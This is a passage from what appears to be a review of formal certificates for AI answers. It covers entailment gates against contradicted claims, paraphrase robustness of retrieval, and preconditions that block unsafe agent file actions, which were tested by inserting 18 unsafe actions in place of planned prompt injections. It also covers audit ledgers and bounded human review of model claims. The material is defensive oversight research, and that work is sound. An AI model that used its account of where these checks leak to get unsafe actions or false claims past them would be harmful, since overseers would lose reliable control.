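Koomullil asks operators to support each assumption with evidence, such as a monthly comparison of the entailment model's outputs with experts' labels. The axiom list alone doesn't show whether that model is right 99% of the time or 60%.

### Evidence for and against a claim

The certificate for an answer's claims works as follows.

1. A model splits the answer into claims and gives each a weight.
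2. A program rejoins the claims and compares the result with the answer, both in a standard form, to catch omissions.
3. An entailment model gives each pair of a claim and a passage three scores, for support, contradiction and neither. The scores add up to 1.
4. For each claim, a program finds the highest support score and the highest contradiction score among the passages.
5. It calls the claim *supported* if only the support score reaches its threshold, *contradicted* if only the contradiction score does, *contested* if both do, and *unknown* if neither does.
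6. It releases the answer only if W(supported) ≥ θₑ and W(contradicted) + W(contested) ≤ θᵣ, where W is a category's share of the total weight.

Suppose the search finds the tenant's addendum but not clause 12, and the assistant answers with four claims. The scores are invented, and the thresholds are 0.7 for support and 0.5 for contradiction.

| Claim | Weight | Support | Contradiction | Status |
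|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice must be in writing | 3 | 0.95 | 0.02 | supported |
| The landlord's agent can accept it | 3 | 0.90 | 0.03 | supported |
| Rent is due until the lease ends | 3 | 0.88 | 0.04 | supported |
| The notice period is 60 days | 1 | 0.10 | 0.89 | contradicted |

Supported claims make up 90% of the weight, so a system that required 80% support and ignored contradictions would release this answer. The gate blocks it because the contradicted share is 10%, which exceeds the θᵣ limit of 5%. If the search had also found clause 12, "60 days" would be contested, and the gate would still block the answer. If the search had found only clause 12, all four claims would be supported, and the gate would release the answer.

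Koomullil proved in Lean that the gate never releases an answer above the limit. The proof is short because the certificate's definition already contains the rule. However, the gate can still release a false claim if the claim's weight is low. If the model had given the notice period a weight of 0.4, the contradicted share would be 0.4/9.4, or 4.3%, and the tenant would receive the false claim. Setting θᵣ to zero prevents this, but then one mistaken contradiction can block a correct answer.

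### Keeping the part that passes

The system can keep the answer's *maximal certifiable residue*, the selection of claims with the greatest total weight that satisfies every rule the operator has set, instead of withholding the whole answer. If the operator requires every claim to be supported, the system deletes the unsupported claim, records it in a log, and gives the tenant the other three. She learns that notice must be in writing but not how much notice to give, which was her question. The method only deletes claims, so it can't replace "60 days" with "30 days".

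Koomullil's example is a medical answer with five claims. The documents contradict the claim about the result of an allergy check, so the method deletes that claim. It also deletes the drug recommendation, which the documents support, because a separate rule requires a passed allergy check first. A filter that removed only contradictions would have kept the recommendation. The remaining answer still includes the dose frequency for the deleted drug, because no rule connects the dose frequency to the recommendation.

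Finding the best selection can be hard when an answer has many claims. An ordinary solver outside the trust boundary can search for it, but Lean must still confirm that no heavier selection passes. That check is easy if each rule concerns a single claim, but it can be very slow if the rules connect many claims.

### Contradictions planted in answers

Koomullil tested the gate on HotpotQA, a set of questions that often require facts from several Wikipedia passages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote short answers from the correct passages, and GPT-5 altered one claim in each of 300 answers, for example by negating it. The test used the 264 altered answers that a majority of a three-model panel judged to be contradicted, along with 203 unaltered answers.

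| Check | Altered answers blocked | Unaltered answers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate, 50% support required | 100% | 6.4% |
| Certificate, 90% support required | 100% | 22.7% |
| Contradiction scores only | 97.7% | 4.4% |
| Vector similarity, cutoff 0.85 | 99.2% | 23.2% |
| Agreement among five samples | 29.2% | 26.1% |

Koomullil highlights the 6.4% figure, although the originally registered setting was 90% support. The certificate did much better than vector similarity, but a simple check for contradictions did about as well. The certificate blocked six more altered answers than that check did, and four more unaltered ones.

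The test also favoured the certificate. GPT-5 altered the claims, was part of the panel and served as the certificate's entailment model, so contradictions that GPT-5 can't recognise were less likely to be included. And because the answers came from the correct passages, the test couldn't include failed searches, such as one that misses the addendum.

The best results came from giving the entailment model all the passages together. When it was given them one at a time, the certificate blocked 35.0% of the unaltered answers, because many claims combined facts from several passages. But when the passages are given together, each claim gets only one set of three scores, which add up to 1. Both thresholds were 0.5 in this test, so a claim could be contested only if its support and contradiction scores were both exactly 0.5. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the test about contested claims,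 such as "60 days" when the search finds both clause 12 and the addendum.

Koomullil reports that all six hypotheses passed, but he had rewritten three of them after seeing earlier results. One had predicted that vector similarity would catch at most 30% of the contradictions, but it could catch all of them. The new version predicted that it couldn't catch them all while blocking 10% or fewer of the unaltered answers. Another had required a 60-point lead over vector similarity at every setting, which was impossible once both methods reached 100%. Koomullil also dropped a measure of agreement between judges that breaks down when they nearly always agree. He discloses these changes, but the rewritten hypotheses can't count as successful predictions.

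### Rewording a question

A second certificate concerns the search. Rewording a question should barely move its vector, while changing the question's meaning should move the vector further. Let R be the largest distance the vector moves under any listed paraphrase, and S the smallest distance it moves under any listed change of meaning. Koomullil tests whether S² − R² is positive.

R also limits how much a paraphrase can change the search scores. Let u and v be the vectors of the question and a paraphrase, and d a document's vector of length 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

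|u·d − v·d| = |(u − v)·d| ≤ ‖u − v‖ ≤ R.

If a document's score is above the search cutoff by more than R, every listed paraphrase will also retrieve it, but a paraphrase that isn't on the list might not.

The pilot used up to 25 paraphrases and 15 changes of meaning per text. On 209 short questions, S² − R² was positive for 29.7% with an OpenAI encoder and 19.6% with an open one, far below the targets of 80% and 60%. A paraphrase can change most of the words in a short question, whereas adding the single word "not" changes its meaning. All 64 longer paragraphs passed the test with the OpenAI encoder, and 63 passed with the open one.

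The type of edit mattered too. In 96.7% of cases with the OpenAI encoder, swapping a name moved a short question's embedding further than changing punctuation or capitals did. Changing one detail, such as a date, moved it further than thorough paraphrases in only 45.0% of cases. Koomullil made this comparison after seeing the main result, so it needs a new test.

R was a poor guide to whether a paraphrase would change the search results. Paraphrases changed the top ten results in 81% to 85% of cases for short questions and 63% to 73% for paragraphs. Predictions based on R had F1 scores of only 0.13 to 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. All three hypotheses about short questions failed. This is a problem for an assistant like the tenant's, because people usually ask short questions.

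### Blocking unsafe actions

A third certificate requires a *precondition* to hold before each action and a *postcondition* to hold after it. If the model proposes deleting a file, for instance, the software that carries out the deletion can first check that the user owns the file, that it is in a permitted folder and that it is over 30 days old.

Koomullil planned to test this with prompt injections, but GPT-5 refused more than 95% of them in a preliminary trial, so the pilot instead inserted 18 unsafe actions directly into an agent's runs on five file-management tasks. The preconditions blocked 12 of the 18 (67%), while a list of forbidden text patterns blocked 5 (28%). With no check, none were blocked. All three setups allowed all six legitimate deletions or similar changes.

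The hypothesis that the preconditions would block at least 95% of the actions failed. Five of the six actions that got through were deletions within a limit of five, and the software correctly blocked the sixth deletion. The other action moved a recent file, and the rule for moving files had no age condition. Excluding the five permitted deletions, the preconditions blocked 12 of 13 actions, or 92%, which is still below the target. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with the certificate, which guarantees only that the software enforces the written rules.

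### Combining the certificates

Koomullil combines steps by limiting how far a change can spread. Let gᵢ be the most that step i can magnify a change in its input, and mᵢ the size of change below which its decision stays the same. The final result stays the same for any initial change smaller than

B = minᵢ mᵢ / (g₁ × … × gᵢ₋₁).

Suppose step 1 doubles changes and has a margin of 0.12, and step 2 has a margin of 0.10. Step 2 then allows an initial change of only 0.10/2 = 0.05, so B is 0.05. If a step gives a yes-or-no result that stays the same, later steps receive identical inputs and impose no further limit. Lean has checked the proof for two steps, but the proof for longer pipelines exists only on paper.

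Koomullil uses R, the largest movement among the paraphrases, as the margin for the search step. This seems mistaken, because an encoder that reacts more strongly to rewording would get a larger margin. The gap between a document's score and the search cutoff would be a more suitable margin.

Even a correct value of B would measure only stability, since an assistant can answer "60 days" to every wording of the question whether or not that is correct. The answer's reliability also depends on the assumptions behind the certificates. If two assumptions each hold for 90% of answers, both hold for between 80% and 90%, depending on how often they fail together. Five assumptions that each hold for 95% of answers could all hold for as few as 75%.

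For this reason, Koomullil's combined record, the *Universal Assurance Card*, has no overall confidence score. It labels an answer "certified", "partial", "residue" or "abstain", and lists separate measurements. Users set their own limits on these measurements. An illustrative policy for legal research accepts up to 2% contradicted and 8% contested content. Koomullil has defined the card in Lean but hasn't added the definition to the compiled code. The card's consistency check allows the label "certified" only if no content is contradicted, but leaves limits on contested content to the user's policy.

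### Valid certificates for a false answer

Suppose the landlord never uploaded the addendum. Clause 12 supports "60 days", no passage contradicts it, and the gate releases the answer. The pipeline might give the same answer to every paraphrase of the question. Lean's kernel accepts the certificates, and the audit finds only the five expected assumptions. All five can even be true, because none of them concerns whether the documents are accurate or complete.

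If the addendum is in the files but the entailment model labels it as neither supporting nor contradicting "60 days", the gate also releases the answer. Here the assumption about entailment is false, but the certificate is still valid because Lean doesn't test that assumption.

Wang and Wu (2026), in *PAGR*, state the assumption about documents explicitly. They describe a search system that stores facts from sources and derives further facts with fixed rules. A learned model can suggest where to look, but it can't certify facts. They prove that if the stored facts are true and the rules are valid, every derived fact is true, since each step applies a valid rule to true facts. Facts are certified only relative to a stated set of evidence and rules.

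Their rules can add facts but not withdraw them. If the system had stored "the notice period is 60 days" from clause 12, adding the addendum would make it store "30 days" as well, and both would count as certified. Someone would have to notice that the 60-day period was no longer correct.

### The calibration conjecture

A confidence score could help if it were accurate. Koomullil conjectures that no system can prove its own confidence scores calibrated without labelled data from outside or an assumption about the cases it will meet. For the score c(x) of a case x, this means that in any range of scores B,

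P(correct | c(x) ∈ B) = E[c(x) | c(x) ∈ B].

The argument for the conjecture is that a system has its own answers and scores but isn't told which answers are right. Suppose it gives each of 100 answers a score of 90%. Perhaps 90 are correct, or only 50. If all the information available to the system is the same in both cases, it can't prove that 90 are correct.

This is persuasive for questions about leases, but Koomullil hasn't proved the conjecture and says a proof would need to treat exchangeability carefully. A proof would also have to define "outside" data. A system that answers mathematical questions could use Lean to confirm some of its own answers, and it isn't obvious whether those results would count as outside labels. Conformal methods already satisfy the condition, because they use human-labelled answers and assume exchangeability.

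### Recording the proof before anyone acts

A company could replace a certificate after a dispute begins, or claim to have used a different version of the checker. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a ledger that lets people add entries but not change existing ones.

1. An authority, such as a tax office, publishes a rule φ that a program can decide for any input x and output y.
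2. An AI system returns an output with a proof that φ(x, y) = 1.
3. An independent program checks the proof.
4. Before acting on the output, the user records a commitment to the query, rule, output, proof, checker version and time.
5. The user reveals the proof only if there is an audit.

If a property manager had recorded "60 days" this way, the company couldn't later deny relying on that answer. If someone found a bug in one version of the checker, an audit could identify the decisions that relied on that version.

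Avni and colleagues built examples for tax calculations, self-driving cars and recommendations, but excluded free-form prose, the authenticity of inputs and the correctness of the published rules. Their ledger therefore adds only accountability to a guarantee like Koomullil's.

### A reviewer with limited time

A human reviewer can stop a false answer before anyone acts on it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang et al., September 2026) works out when a person who can't check a model's whole argument can still rely on a limited number of checks.

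The reviewer starts with an evidence value of 1. Let q be the highest probability that a correctly performed check passes a false claim, and c the lowest probability that the reviewer performs a check correctly. A false claim then passes a check with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

Each pass multiplies the evidence value by 1/q̄, and any failure ends the review with a rejection. The reviewer accepts the claim when the value reaches 1/δ, which is 20 if δ is 5%. If the claim is false, the value is multiplied by 1/q̄ with probability at most q̄ and otherwise falls to zero, so on average it never increases. The value therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however the model adapts its answers.

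For a true claim, the model must also respond adequately. If it does so with probability at least a in each round, n checks accept the claim with probability at least (ac)ⁿ. A reviewer with limited time therefore gets a useful guarantee under these conditions:

- The claim and the records stay fixed during the review.
- Each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model replies.
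- The reviewer has a known minimum chance of performing each check correctly, even if the model's reply is misleading.
- Enough checks fit into the available time to reach the threshold, but few enough that a true claim will probably pass them all.

In one of the paper's examples, using any fixed number of checks from 2 to 11 keeps false acceptances below 10% and false rejections below 20%. The reviewer can also ask follow-up questions, provided each round still has a fixed chance of including a suitable random check.

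Random checks can be inefficient. Suppose a conference schedule must meet 20 requirements, and the organiser repeatedly picks one at random and checks it, getting 98% of checks right. If only one requirement fails, q is 95% and q̄ is 95.1%, so she needs 60 passes to reach an evidence value of 20. Even if the model always responds adequately, the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct schedule is only 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. Checking each requirement once would be better because she would have at most a 2% chance of accepting a faulty schedule and at least a 67% chance of accepting a correct one.

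Small checks work better when each one is powerful. Zhang and colleagues compare five rounds of Freivalds' matrix test with direct matrix multiplication, using the same total effort for both. They aim for at most 5% false acceptances and 10% false rejections.

| Review | Highest chance of accepting a false claim | Lowest chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| Direct multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
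| Five Freivalds tests | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the Freivalds tests meet both targets, but this result depends on an assumed figure for the mental demand of direct multiplication. If that figure were half as large, direct multiplication would also meet both targets, with bounds of 3.4% and 96.6%.

The experiments used a second language model as the reviewer and had no human participants. Answers that this model accepted without revision were more accurate than the others for some tasks and model pairs, but not all. Anyone using the guarantee would still have to measure how reliably people perform the checks.
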